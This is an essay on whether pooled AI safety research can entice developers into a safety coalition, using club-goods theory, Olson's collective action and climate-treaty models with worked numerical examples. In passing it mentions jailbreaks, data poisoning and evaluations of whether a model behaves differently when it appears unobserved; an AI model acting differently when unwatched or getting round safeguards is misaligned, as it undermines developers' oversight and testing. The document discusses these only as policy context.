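# Shared AI safety research as an incentive to join a coalition of developers

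## Club goods, public goods and coalitions of AI developers

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this research themselves. One idea for governing AI is for these companies to form a coalition. Members would accept common safety commitments, such as testing models before release and holding back any that fail, and would pool the safety research they fund, conduct or exchange.

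A coalition can offer its pooled safety research to developers that could join but have not, if they take on its commitments. But AI researchers publish a great deal, companies release code, and staff take what they know to new employers. If developers can get the research without joining, it gives them little reason to join.

Members of a coalition may have to give up a lot. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company may sacrifice to develop AI responsibly, including money and staff for testing and data curation, performance (its example is a speed limit on self-driving cars), revenue from products the company decides not to build, and perhaps the advantage of reaching the market first. The paper notes that being first is not always an advantage, and that a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research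 and mistakes. Where being first is an advantage, a commitment to slow down is probably the largest sacrifice a coalition could ask of its members.

### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can deny it to people who have not paid or joined. A sandwich is both rival and excludable. National defence is neither, because protecting one more resident takes nothing from the rest, and an army cannot defend a street without also defending the residents who have not paid their taxes. The combinations of these two properties give four kinds of good, shown here with an example of each from AI.

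| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an hour of computing time on a company's AI chips | Common good: human-written text on the open web |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a confidential set of safety tests that coalition members share | Public good: a published method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests |

Copying a web page does not use it up, but Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argue that AI developers deplete web text indirectly. Machine-written falsehoods make good material harder to find, and people who get their answers from a chatbot stop visiting the sites the answers came from, so a site like Stack Exchange loses advertising revenue and perhaps contributors. They propose a public trust that would control the data and license it to commercial developers for a share of revenue. If it worked, the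 trust would make web text excludable, moving it from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Excludability therefore depends partly on law and institutions as well as on the nature of the good.

Textbooks usually trace the theory of public goods to Paul Samuelson's short paper of 1954. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, shows that Samuelson defined them by non-rivalry alone, meaning that one person's consumption subtracts nothing from anyone else's. Richard Musgrave first defined public goods by both non-rivalry and non-excludability in 1969, and the four-way table comes from a 1973 textbook that he wrote with Peggy Musgrave. The distinction matters for a coalition of AI developers because nearly all research findings are non-rival. A second company can apply a training method without taking it away from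 the first. Whether the coalition can keep the second company from getting the method remains open, and Samuelson's definition doesn't cover that question.

Samuelson's theory also covered only purely private and purely public goods. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) addressed the goods in between. Its example was a swimming pool that costs more than any one household would pay, but that several households can share. Each new member lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded, and the club is at its best size when the loss from adding one more member equals the saving. A purely public good does not get crowded, so no finite club is large enough.

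Most safety research seems to stay just as useful when more developers share it, which suggests that a coalition should welcome every developer it can get. Confidential test questions are an exception. They become less useful with each additional company that holds them, because they are more likely to end up in some model's training data, after which a good score proves very little. A coalition that pools such material therefore has a reason to stay small that is unrelated to bargaining.

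Buchanan thought a club must be able to exclude people. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces this part of the theory through Buchanan's articles and letters. In his 1965 article, Buchanan wrote that people will be "reluctant to enter voluntarily into cost-sharing arrangements" if they expect to get the benefits without becoming full members. A developer that stays out of the coalition but reads its papers is in roughly that position. Buchanan believed that flexible enough property law would make exclusion possible for almost anything, including lighthouses and vaccines. For safety research, the corresponding tools would be confidentiality agreements, employment contracts and a decision not to publish. All of these have drawbacks, and judging how well they keep research from outsiders requires evidence.

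### Free-riding and selective incentives

Free-riding means benefiting from a good that others pay for without contributing to it. Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear statement in English of why people free-ride in a footnote that Musgrave published in 1939. When many people fund a service they all use, one person who cuts his contribution gains, because the service hardly changes and nobody retaliates. If everyone reasons the same way, the service shrinks. Some earlier writers had treated free-riders as a "pathological group", but by the middle of the century economists saw free-riding as ordinary rational behaviour.

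*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) extended the argument from taxes to organisations of every kind, including trade unions, cartels and lobbies. Members of a large group may fully agree on what they want and still fail to act, because each will benefit from any result whether or not they helped. Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary dues, despite its citizens' patriotism. His only criterion for a collective good is non-excludability, meaning that if one member of the group consumes it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others.

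On this account, a selective incentive gets such a group to act. This is a benefit that goes only to those who join or contribute, such as cheap travel insurance for union members, or a penalty that falls only on those who do not. Olson added in a footnote that the incentive works only if it is worth more to the member than his share of the cost.

Applied to a coalition of AI developers, the condition fits in one line. Let *V* be what the pooled research is worth to a holdout, *C* what the safety commitments would cost it, and *L* the leakage, meaning the share of the research's value that reaches it anyway. Joining brings the holdout only the part that has not leaked, so it has a reason to join when

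(1 − *L*) × *V* > *C*.

A holdout might put the value of the research at 10 and the burden of the commitments at 4, in arbitrary units. If half the research's value leaks to non-members, membership brings an extra 5 and the holdout joins, but if 70% leaks, membership brings only 3 and the holdout stays out. The break-even point is 60%. If the burden were more than 10, the holdout would stay out even if nothing leaked. As far as is known, nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI developer, so the inequality is mainly useful for tracking which facts an argument depends on.

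Olson meant his strict conclusion for large groups, which he called "latent", but only a few companies are at the frontier of AI. He also described two kinds of smaller group. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the common good that it would pay for all of it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do that, but each notices what the others do, and whether they get the good depends on whether they manage to organise. Frontier developers look most like an intermediate group. If a leading company joins a safety coalition, the whole industry becomes noticeably safer, and the company itself benefits, for example from a lower chance of an accident that turns the public against AI. Other members may also make their commitments conditional on its decision.

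If *S* is this extra gain, the condition becomes (1 − *L*) × *V* + *S* > *C*, and the research only has to cover the part of the commitments' cost that *S* does not. *S* is probably close to zero for a small developer. It might be considerable for one of the largest, although Olson warned that even small groups usually provide less than the best amount of a shared good, and that their biggest members tend to bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

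### Safety, safety knowledge and access

Discussions of AI safety as a public good often use one word for three different things.

Safety as an outcome means that AI systems do not cause disasters. Everyone benefits from this, including companies that did nothing for it, and nobody can be excluded. A coalition therefore cannot use it as a reward for joining, because a company that stays out misses only the extra safety that its own joining would add.

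Safety knowledge is what people need to know to make AI safe. A company may or may not be able to keep it from others.

Access means the use of particular people, models, data and computers. Those who control these resources can easily refuse access. For example, a company decides who may examine the internals of its unreleased models. Researchers' time is also limited, and a researcher who spends a month at one firm cannot spend it at another.

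Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues come close to this division in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They class computing infrastructure, funding and specialised talent as rival and excludable, but argue that the knowledge produced by safety research often behaves like a public good. To support the second claim, they observe that safety measures protect people far beyond the organisation that developed them. Their example is interpretability research, where they say intellectual property law may restrict findings for a time but the findings eventually influence the whole field. This argument is rather quick, because protection can spread without the knowledge behind it. A company that builds a better filter against requests for help with weapons makes people on other continents a little safer, but its competitors may still have no idea how the filter works.

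The words "for a time" also matter more for a coalition than for a theory of global public goods. Lead time, the period in which members have a result and outsiders do not, may be all a coalition can offer. Blomquist and colleagues allow that the expertise needed to implement safety practices may be rival and temporarily excludable.

*L* depends on the particular holdout as well as on the body of research, because the same research doesn't leak equally to everyone. Olson gives the example of a parade, which people whose windows overlook the route can watch for free, while those who can see it only from the stands have to buy a seat. Similarly, a large AI developer with its own safety team can perhaps rebuild a method from a published description, while a smaller one may need someone to show it how.

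Shared safety research includes several kinds of knowledge. One is training techniques, which shape what a model does, such as getting it to refuse help with a nerve agent while still helping chemistry students. A paper can often convey the central idea of a technique, but the many small judgements needed to make it work may be tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is learned by working together.

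Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided, and what it tends to do, such as whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. A company can publish the design of a test and keep the questions secret. Interpretability tools help researchers examine the computations inside a model instead of judging it by its answers. Many of these tools are software that anyone with a copy can run, but only on a model whose internals they can access, so the tools are of limited use without that access.

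Threat information covers attacks and misuse, such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards or a criminal group's attempts to exploit a model. It resembles the fraud warnings that banks share with one another, and it quickly becomes outdated.

Leading AI developers already share some safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit whose members exchange information under a formal agreement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and other companies have joined since.

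### Four views and three questions of fact

People disagree about whether a coalition can use pooled safety research to attract holdouts. The most sceptical view is that it cannot, because most of the research soon becomes public and the rest is worth too little to persuade developers to make serious commitments. Others argue that a coalition can keep some of the research to its members for long enough to matter, particularly the parts that depend on access, confidentiality or tacit knowledge.

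Two other positions concern what developers ought to do, regardless of the effect on recruitment. One is that they should share safety research with everyone, since a technique may prevent the most harm when used by a company that would never have joined the coalition. The other is that they should withhold some of it because it is dual-use, meaning that it also helps people build more capable systems or attack existing ones. Blomquist and colleagues describe the same tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of risky capabilities. Either position is compatible with the sceptical view, and a person could reasonably want some research published and some withheld.

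Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is how fast safety knowledge reaches outsiders. If it takes weeks, the sceptics are largely right and secrecy achieves little; if it takes years, a coalition has something to trade, and withholding dangerous findings might work. The second is whether developers use the safety research they can already get for free. A company that ignores published methods is unlikely to accept demanding commitments to get unpublished ones, and giving it more research would not do much good either. The third is whether shared research has ever brought a firm into a coalition that it would otherwise have stayed out of.

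## The case that pooled safety research cannot draw in holdouts

Sceptics about the research offer can accept the earlier inequality, under which a holdout joins if the value to it of the research that has not leaked exceeds the burden of the commitments. They think that value is small. Replacing the single figure for leakage with two quantities makes their argument clearer. Evidence might settle both how long members have the research to themselves and how much of it a developer would use.

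### The joining condition

Let *V* be what the coalition's research is worth to a developer that gets it immediately and uses all of it. *V* may come from fewer public failures, sales to customers who need a reliable product, or a lower risk of lawsuits. It can be much smaller than the research's value to society. A method that makes a rare disaster less likely mostly benefits people who have never dealt with the developer, so it may add little to *V*.

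Research also goes out of date, because a method for finding flaws in one generation of models may not work on the next. Suppose the research stays useful for *T* months and its value arrives evenly, at *V*/*T* a month. If outsiders get it *d* months after members do, only members benefit from it for those *d* months, so joining adds *V* × (*d*/*T*). The fraction *d*/*T* replaces 1 − *L* in the earlier condition. It cannot exceed 1, because a leak after *T* months gives outsiders nothing useful and so has the same effect as no leak.

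The formula also applies to a coalition that produces research continuously. If results stay useful for 24 months, a member can always use the past 24 months of work. A holdout that gets everything three months late lacks only the newest three months of that work, so it has seven-eighths of what a member has.

Developers may not use all the research they receive. A company may have too few engineers to implement a method, or it may reject the method because of its safety tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance of using it). Let *a* be the share of the research's value that the developer would realise. It multiplies the whole research term, because research that a company would never use is worth nothing to it, however early it arrives.

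Members may also get other things that outsiders do not, such as computing time, a vote on the coalition's rules or a certificate that reassures customers. Call the value of these *E*. Finally, *c* is the cost of joining. It consists of any dues plus the burden of the commitments, minus whatever the developer gains because its own restraint makes the industry safer (the extra gain *S* in the earlier condition). The developer joins if

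*aV*(*d*/*T*) + *E* > *c*.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Suppose the research is worth 100 over a useful life of 24 months, joining costs 30, and the coalition offers nothing else (*E* = 0). The table gives the value of joining for different lead times.

| Lead time (*d*) | Developer uses all of the research (*a* = 1) | Developer uses 40% of it (*a* = 0.4) |
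|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5, stays out | 5, stays out |
| 12 months | 50, joins | 20, stays out |
| 24 months | 100, joins | 40, joins |

Rearranging the condition gives the break-even lead time, *T*(*c* − *E*)/(*aV*). It is 7.2 months for the developer that uses all the research and 18 months for the one that uses 40%. A developer that would use less than 30% of the research stays out even if none of it leaks, because 30% of 100 just covers the cost of joining.

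With a lead of three months, even the developer that uses everything will join only if the other benefits are worth more than 17.5 to it, compared with 12.5 from the research. This roughly matches the sceptics' view that if a coalition does attract holdouts, it will mostly do so with something other than its research. Whether they are right depends heavily on measured lead times and on how much published safety research developers already use.

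Assuming that value arrives evenly may understate the benefit of joining the coalition. Some research is worth most in its first weeks, for example when a company is about to release a model and needs to fix a weakness that members have just found. If the research lost half its remaining value every six months, a three-month lead would be worth about 29 instead of 12.5, just short of the cost. The lead also lasts until an outsider can use a result, which may be well after the paper comes out, so fast publication alone doesn't prove the sceptics' case.

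On the other hand, *a* and *c* are probably negatively correlated, which hurts the coalition. A careful developer already tests its models thoroughly, so it would use most of the pool and lose little by accepting the rules. If it uses 90% of the research and loses 10 by joining, a three-month lead is enough to persuade it, since the lead is worth 11.25 to it. A careless developer might use only 20% of the research and lose 50 by accepting the rules. It would stay out even if nothing leaked, because the whole pool would be worth only 20 to it. On these assumptions, the offer appeals most to the developers that would change least by joining.

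The pattern may not hold for every developer. Some may do little safety work because they lack experienced staff, and they might use much of the pooled research if members helped them apply it. For such a company, *a* would be low outside the coalition and high inside it. The offer would then be stronger than the formula implies, although much of its appeal would come from the help.

### Research that a large developer would do anyway

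The best reply to the sceptics is Olson's idea of a "privileged" group, in which one member gains enough from a public good to pay its whole cost. Suppose a research project costs 25 and brings developers a total benefit of 100. A developer would pay for the project alone if its share of the benefit were 40, but not if it were 10.

This seems to give a developer a reason to join even when *d* is zero. A developer whose work adds 40 to the value of the pool gains 40 even if all of the research is public from the first day, and joining costs only 30.

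A large developer can get the gain of 40 without joining the coalition. It can hire the same researchers, do the same work and publish it without accepting any of the coalition's rules. After paying 25 for the project, it is 15 better off. If it does the same work as a member, it still gains 15 from the research but loses 30 from the commitments. It gets the 40 either way, so that gain gives it no reason to join. Olson's point gives a good reason to expect large developers to fund some safety research on their own, but no reason to expect them to accept a rule against releasing a model that fails its tests.

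Some contributions do require membership. For example, a study that compares unreleased models from several companies is possible only if those companies agree to share them. If 10 of the 40 depended on such access, that 10 would count towards *E*. It would not be enough by itself to make joining worthwhile, but it might be when added to a lead of several months.

A coalition could also announce that its members will fund a research programme only if the largest outsider joins. The outsider could then no longer count on reading the results without joining. However, if it refused, members would have to give up research they want themselves, and the outsider may not believe they would.

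Olson observed that when a group needs everyone to take part, a single holdout has extraordinary bargaining power and may be able to demand most of the gain. A commitment to slow down could have this problem if it is worth little unless every frontier developer keeps it. The last large holdout might then get both the research and weaker rules, which would give other developers a reason to wait for similar terms.

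Smaller developers have even less reason to join. Once they can read what the largest companies publish, they may have more safety research than they would have paid for. In a dictionary entry on collective action, Olson (2008) calls this outcome the "exploitation of the great by the small".

A different reply is that the joining condition uses research only as a reward. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies collaborate on shared research and engineering problems as one of four ways to make cooperation in general more likely. They expect companies to cooperate more readily when they trust each other and when a company that keeps its side of a bargain has little to lose if others do not. Researchers who have worked together for a year may find it easier to judge whether another company would keep a promise, which would make it less risky for their own company to make one. This would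 not require keeping any results secret, but the companies would have to work together before the holdout accepted any commitments, so the coalition could not use that work as a reward for joining.

### Spillovers and the undersupply of safety research

Large developers may do some safety research anyway, but probably too little, as Olson's warning about small groups suggests. Each company stops funding research when the next project would cost more than it is worth to that company alone.

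*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a simple model to estimate how far carbon prices fall short of the efficient level when countries act alone. Each country sets a price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions multiplied by its share of the world economy. With ten equal countries, each price would be 10% of the efficient level. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average is about 12%. By the same reasoning, if five equal AI developers shared all the benefits of safety research, each would have a fifth of the group's incentive to fund it. The true fraction would be lower because the public also benefits.

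In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies the economics of spillovers to AI safety research. Economists find that the benefits of intangible assets such as algorithms spread to other companies more often than those of other assets, and nearly all safety research is intangible. Companies also have to pay for exploratory research in advance, and it costs the same however much they later sell. Competition makes this worse because each company has a smaller share of the market from which to recover the expense.

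Trout expects some kinds of safety research to be more undersupplied than others. Companies have put a lot of work into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the models they sell depend on it. The undersupply should be worst for research that might lead to entirely new ways of building safe systems, or that deals with rare catastrophes. Customers rarely notice such work, so it gives a company little advantage over its competitors.

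The reasoning seems sound, but there is little direct evidence of how much research is missing. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought society should give safety research more or much more priority. The survey measures opinion, and the experts may have had causes other than spillovers in mind. Trout also blames the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and the article recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, though the company did not fund the research.

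Undersupply is a good reason to pool research, but it doesn't make the results more useful for recruiting members. Suppose an exploratory project costs 25 and is worth 10 to each of five developers. None would fund it alone, but together they would pay 5 each and gain 5 each after costs. If the results are public immediately, however, a developer that drops out gets the full 10 for nothing, provided the other four continue. They probably would, since each would then pay 6.25 for something worth 10. To remove the incentive to leave, members would have to keep the results private for at least half of the results' useful life, so that a developer that left would get no more than 5.

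Trout's solution is to require developers by law to insure against catastrophes through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers would in effect be buying into a joint venture on safety research. The insurer would have a reason to fund the work because it would bear the losses, and no company could save money by leaving. This might produce the missing research, but developers would join because the law required it, not because the research persuaded them.

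### Climate treaties linked to research cooperation

The closest formal precedent is in the economics of climate treaties. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cutting to them. *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) examines whether a treaty can overcome this by offering its signatories a share in joint research. In its model, an otherwise unstable environmental agreement becomes stable when countries link it to an agreement on research.

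The argument depends on a distinction between profitable and stable agreements, which Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) define formally in *International Environmental Agreements*. An agreement is profitable if every signatory is better off than it would be with no agreement. It is stable if no signatory would do better by leaving while the others stayed, and no outsider would do better by joining. Many agreements are profitable but not stable. For example, every AI developer might prefer having a safety coalition to having none, but still prefer to stay outside it while the others join.

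In the basic model of an emissions treaty, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories choose their emissions as a single player, while the others choose separately. Usually only a few countries sign, and the rest free-ride on them. Linking the treaty to a club good can enlarge the group, because a country that leaves loses something it cannot get elsewhere. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* describes the same mechanism, in which a country that does not cooperate on the environment loses the benefits of technological cooperation.

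The result requires low leakage. Carraro and Siniscalco say that the linkage helps when few of the benefits of innovation spill over to non-signatories, and their 1997 model of research cooperation sets those spillovers at zero, which makes *d*/*T* equal to 1 in the joining condition. Their work therefore shows what a coalition could do with research it kept to itself, but does not answer sceptics who doubt that a coalition could keep it.

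Linking research to membership can also make members want to exclude outsiders who would like to join, which matters for companies that compete with one another. Joint research lets signatories produce more cheaply than outsiders, but this advantage shrinks as more countries share it, and each additional partner adds less to the research. A member's gain may therefore rise as the coalition grows and then fall while some outsiders still want to join.

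Olson noted that the same firms may welcome allies when they lobby for lower taxes and resent newcomers when they divide up a market. AI developers could easily be in the same position. Safety research that also makes a product more reliable helps with both safety and competition, so it may be the part of the pool that a holdout wants most and that members are least willing to give to a competitor.

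Scott Barrett, an economist who works on international agreements, asked in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) whether a climate treaty would do better if it focused on developing and adopting new technologies instead of limiting emissions. According to *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009), he concluded that in general it would not.

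Barrett assumes the opposite of Carraro and Siniscalco about leakage. He treats research as a public good that every country can use, so *d* is zero. Countries may still fund it. If the technology requires a certain total investment and the expected benefits are large enough, no country gains by cutting its contribution, because the whole project would then fail. Free-riding returns when countries have to adopt the technology, because adopting it can cost a country more than that country gains by doing so, even though the world as a whole gains.

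Few countries may end up cooperating, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that adopts loses 3.5 but brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten adopt, each gains 6.5. In a coalition of five, each member gains 1.5, but a member that left would gain 4, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to adopt. A coalition of four is stable, because if one member left, the remaining three would stop adopting and the country that left would gain nothing. The four members gain 0.5 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each.

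Free safety research could have a similar problem. Suppose every developer knows how to build a monitor that catches dangerous answers, but the monitor slows down its products. Only the developers that use the monitor have slower products, but every developer benefits from the lower risk of an accident that discredits the industry. Publishing the design doesn't make the monitor any faster. This is one reason *a* could be low even among developers that fully understand the research.

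Barrett found an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more countries adopt them. A common format for reporting AI incidents might be an example, because each company's reports are more useful when others use the same format. Once enough developers adopted it, though, the rest would have a reason to use it too, whether or not they joined a coalition.

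Hoel and de Zeeuw's result counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view. They keep Barrett's assumption that research is fully public, but in their model additional research makes the technology cheaper to adopt, and countries decide whether to join before they invest. Under some conditions a large coalition is then stable, even though countries outside it can use all the research.

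In an invented example, ten countries acting separately each spend 6 on research, which lowers the cost of adoption to 1. All ten adopt, and each gets 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. Eight of them could instead share a smaller programme that costs 20 in total, adopt at a cost of 2 each, and get 8 − 2 − 2.5 = 3.5. If one left, the other seven would get only about 2.1 each by continuing, so they would disband and everyone would go back to 3. No member gains by leaving, so the coalition of eight holds.

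So full leakage does not always rule out a large coalition. But the members stay because each expects the arrangement to collapse if it leaves. The two countries outside gain 8 each, more than twice as much as each member, and the research gives them no reason to join. The result also depends on what countries would do without a coalition. If they would never separately fund enough research to make adoption worthwhile, Hoel and de Zeeuw find that the stable coalition achieves very little, a result similar to Barrett's.

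There are few frontier AI developers, so one departure could plausibly end a coalition. That risk may help keep members in a coalition that already includes most developers, but it is less useful for recruiting a developer that has stayed out from the beginning and has seen the coalition operate without it.

### Clubs held together by penalties

Nordhaus's proposal relies on penalties and does not use research. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He assumes complete leakage, meaning that every country benefits from lower emissions whether or not it belongs, so the tariff has to supply the whole incentive to join.

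He thinks such an incentive is necessary because of what he calls the small coalition paradox. Two countries can both gain by agreeing to cut emissions further than either would alone. As more countries join, the agreement becomes more ambitious, the carbon price it requires moves further from what each member would choose for itself, and leaving becomes more tempting. His simple model produces stable coalitions of only two or three when all countries are identical. A coalition of AI developers might also become harder to hold together as it grew, because a company could win more customers by being the only one that had not agreed to slow down.

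Nordhaus tested the proposal in a model of 15 regions. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would add $11.6 billion a year to its spending on emission cuts and reduce its climate damage by $3.4 billion a year. Without a tariff, the United States would therefore be $8.2 billion a year better off outside.

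A 4% tariff reverses the decision. The United States would lose $15.6 billion a year as an outsider, while as a member it would gain $36.7 billion from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Joining then has a net advantage of $44.1 billion. In the joining condition, *c* is 8.2, the research term is zero and *E* is 52.3. Most of *E* comes from collecting the tariff rather than avoiding it, and that part would shrink as fewer countries were left to tax. The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate.

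Nordhaus then ran the model for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff at any of the four carbon prices. When the carbon price was low, small tariffs were enough to bring in most or all of the regions. At $100 a tonne, some stayed out even with a tariff of 10%, the highest he tried. At moderate tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50, because so many regions chose to face the tariff rather than join.

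If safety commitments work the same way, a modest reward may persuade developers to accept modest commitments, such as publishing a safety policy, but achieve nothing when the commitment is to delay a profitable model. A coalition that insisted on the stricter commitment could end up with fewer members and less safety overall than one that asked for less. This is an analogy, and Nordhaus's figures don't measure how much AI developers would pay to avoid a delay.

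Withholding research also differs from the tariffs in Nordhaus's model, which benefit the members who impose them and so give them no reason to stop. Members of a safety coalition might gain a commercial advantage by keeping research from a competitor, but they could also be harmed if that competitor had an accident the research could have prevented.

Penalties strong enough to change a holdout's decision also have problems. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) agrees that a climate treaty has to enforce participation, but warns that potent trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. It recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases instead. AI companies cannot impose tariffs. The closest they could come is refusing to supply a holdout with computing power or other services, and competition authorities might well object if several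 leading companies did that together.

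## The case that some safety knowledge can be kept to members

Some safety knowledge spreads much less easily than research that anyone can read within weeks, about which the sceptics have a good argument. In the joining condition, pooled research is worth *aV*(*d*/*T*) to a holdout, so its value rises with the time outsiders wait for it (*d*) as a share of the time it stays useful (*T*). If a training method stays useful for two years and outsiders get it two months late, they lose a twelfth of its value. With the same delay, they lose all the value of a warning about an attack that is useful for only two months.

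A coalition might therefore have a real advantage in some kinds of knowledge and almost none in others, depending on what keeps outsiders from getting each kind. The barrier could be a contract, a safety restriction, the difficulty of learning a skill or the lack of a suitable model.

### Why some knowledge is hard to copy

Threat information is probably the easiest safety knowledge to keep private. Developers can test their safeguards against collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. They can also collect threat indicators, which are signs of a particular attacker, such as an unusual pattern of account activity. Members can sign an agreement not to pass this material on. They would probably keep much of it private anyway, because publishing a jailbreak that still works helps people who want to use it. By the time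 an outsider sees an old list, developers may have fixed the weaknesses on it and attackers may have switched to other methods.

Because threat information goes out of date quickly, a coalition has to keep producing it. If a developer joined for a month and then left, the information it took would soon be useless, which helps the coalition keep its members. But a developer considering joining has to guess what the others will contribute next year, and it may doubt that competitors will keep telling each other their weaknesses.

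Some tests are hard to get because their contents are dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models about practical problems in virus laboratories, and its developers restrict access to the questions. A company without access could create a similar test but would have to find virologists to write and check the questions.

This sort of restriction is a weak basis for recruiting members. It is meant to keep the test questions from people who might misuse them, so the natural condition for access is secure storage. A developer that could store the questions securely could reasonably expect to get the test without also promising to delay its models.

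A coalition can keep tacit knowledge among its members without restricting it. Suppose a team tests whether a model can break into a computer network and finds that it cannot. An experienced tester might notice that the model failed only because it had poor tools or too little time. The tester could write down some advice, but much of the judgement comes from having run many such tests. The same is true of training large models, where small decisions about data and settings can determine whether a safety method works.

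A coalition can pass on this knowledge by lending a holdout its experienced staff. Their time is limited, so each member would get less help as the coalition grew. That help might still be the coalition's most attractive offer to a developer that wants to do more safety work but doesn't know how. The coalition would lose its advantage if those staff later took jobs with outsiders.

Other results depend on a company's own models or computers. An outsider may read that a method made an unreleased model more honest, but cannot check the result or find out why the method worked without the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour). Some experiments also require training a large model several times, which few outsiders can afford.

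Companies already use access as a benefit of membership. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary by aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. Its members get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has described as far more capable than any publicly available system. A developer that declined to join could not get the same benefit by reading about the model.

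Exclusive access would appeal less to the largest holdouts. A developer with its own frontier model can run many of the same experiments on that model, and may learn more from them than from results about a competitor's model. A smaller developer can't do this, but the coalition probably cares less about whether it joins.

### Held-out tests and the best size of a club

A held-out test is a set of questions that its owner keeps private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Publishing the questions can make the test unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, became a common measure of how well models write software. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer useful for this purpose, partly because leading models had been trained on some of the problems and partly because many of the problems it checked had faulty marking.

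Of all safety knowledge, held-out tests are the most like the goods in Buchanan's theory of clubs. Their owner can keep outsiders from using them, and they get worse as more people use them, like the swimming pool in Buchanan's example. Even if the questions never reach a model's training data, a company that sees its score after every attempt can keep adjusting its model until the score improves, without necessarily making the model safer.

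A simple model shows why such a club has a best size. Suppose a test costs *F* to build and *n* members split the cost equally. The test is worth *v* to each member if it stays secret, and each member has a chance *p* of spoiling it for everyone. The test then survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and each member can expect to gain

*v*(1 − *p*)ⁿ − *F*/*n*.

Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the test more likely to be useless. The table uses invented values of *v* = 20 and *F* = 30.

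| Chance that each member spoils the test (*p*) | Best number of members | Expected gain to each member |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 15.2 |
| 5% | 6 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 5 | 5.8 |

If the chance is 5%, each member of a club of 12 would get 8.3, compared with 9.7 in a club of six. However, the combined gain keeps rising until the club has about 19 members, because up to that point each newcomer gains more from the test than the others lose by admitting it. Existing members would therefore want to close the club while admitting outsiders would still increase the combined gain. In their work on climate treaties, Carraro and Siniscalco found a similar problem, in which members stop wanting new partners before outsiders stop wanting to join.

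All developers in the model are equally careful, which makes the problem look easier than it is. If a coalition particularly wants a holdout to join because it is careless, admitting it would give the secret questions to the company most likely to spoil them.

Members could leave the questions with an independent evaluator, which would run the test on each company's model and report the score. But if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could record the questions when the evaluator sends them, so the evaluator would need the developer to promise not to. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a promise of this kind, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Under the proposed terms, each company would let the other probe its commercial models for weaknesses, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data.

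An arrangement like this would let the coalition grow, but holdouts would have less reason to join. Members would get a score and perhaps some advice, but the evaluator could often score any model on sale to the public, even if its developer had not joined.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is the best example of a group that keeps safety information to its members. Torres reported in *Tech Titans Forge New Frontier* (2023) that the Forum's founders would admit organisations that develop frontier models, show a commitment to making them safe and are ready to contribute to the Forum's work. The founders also planned a public library of solutions, so they did not intend to keep everything private.

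In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. It had spent the previous year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum said it was for managing serious risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information, which at that stage only members could receive:

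- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws. These include jailbreaks and other ways of getting round a model's safeguards, as well as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from.
- Threats. These are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members may share information about who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern. These are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

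Some of the Forum's first briefings were about work its members had published, including Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about this work, which probably saved them time, but outsiders could read the publications too.

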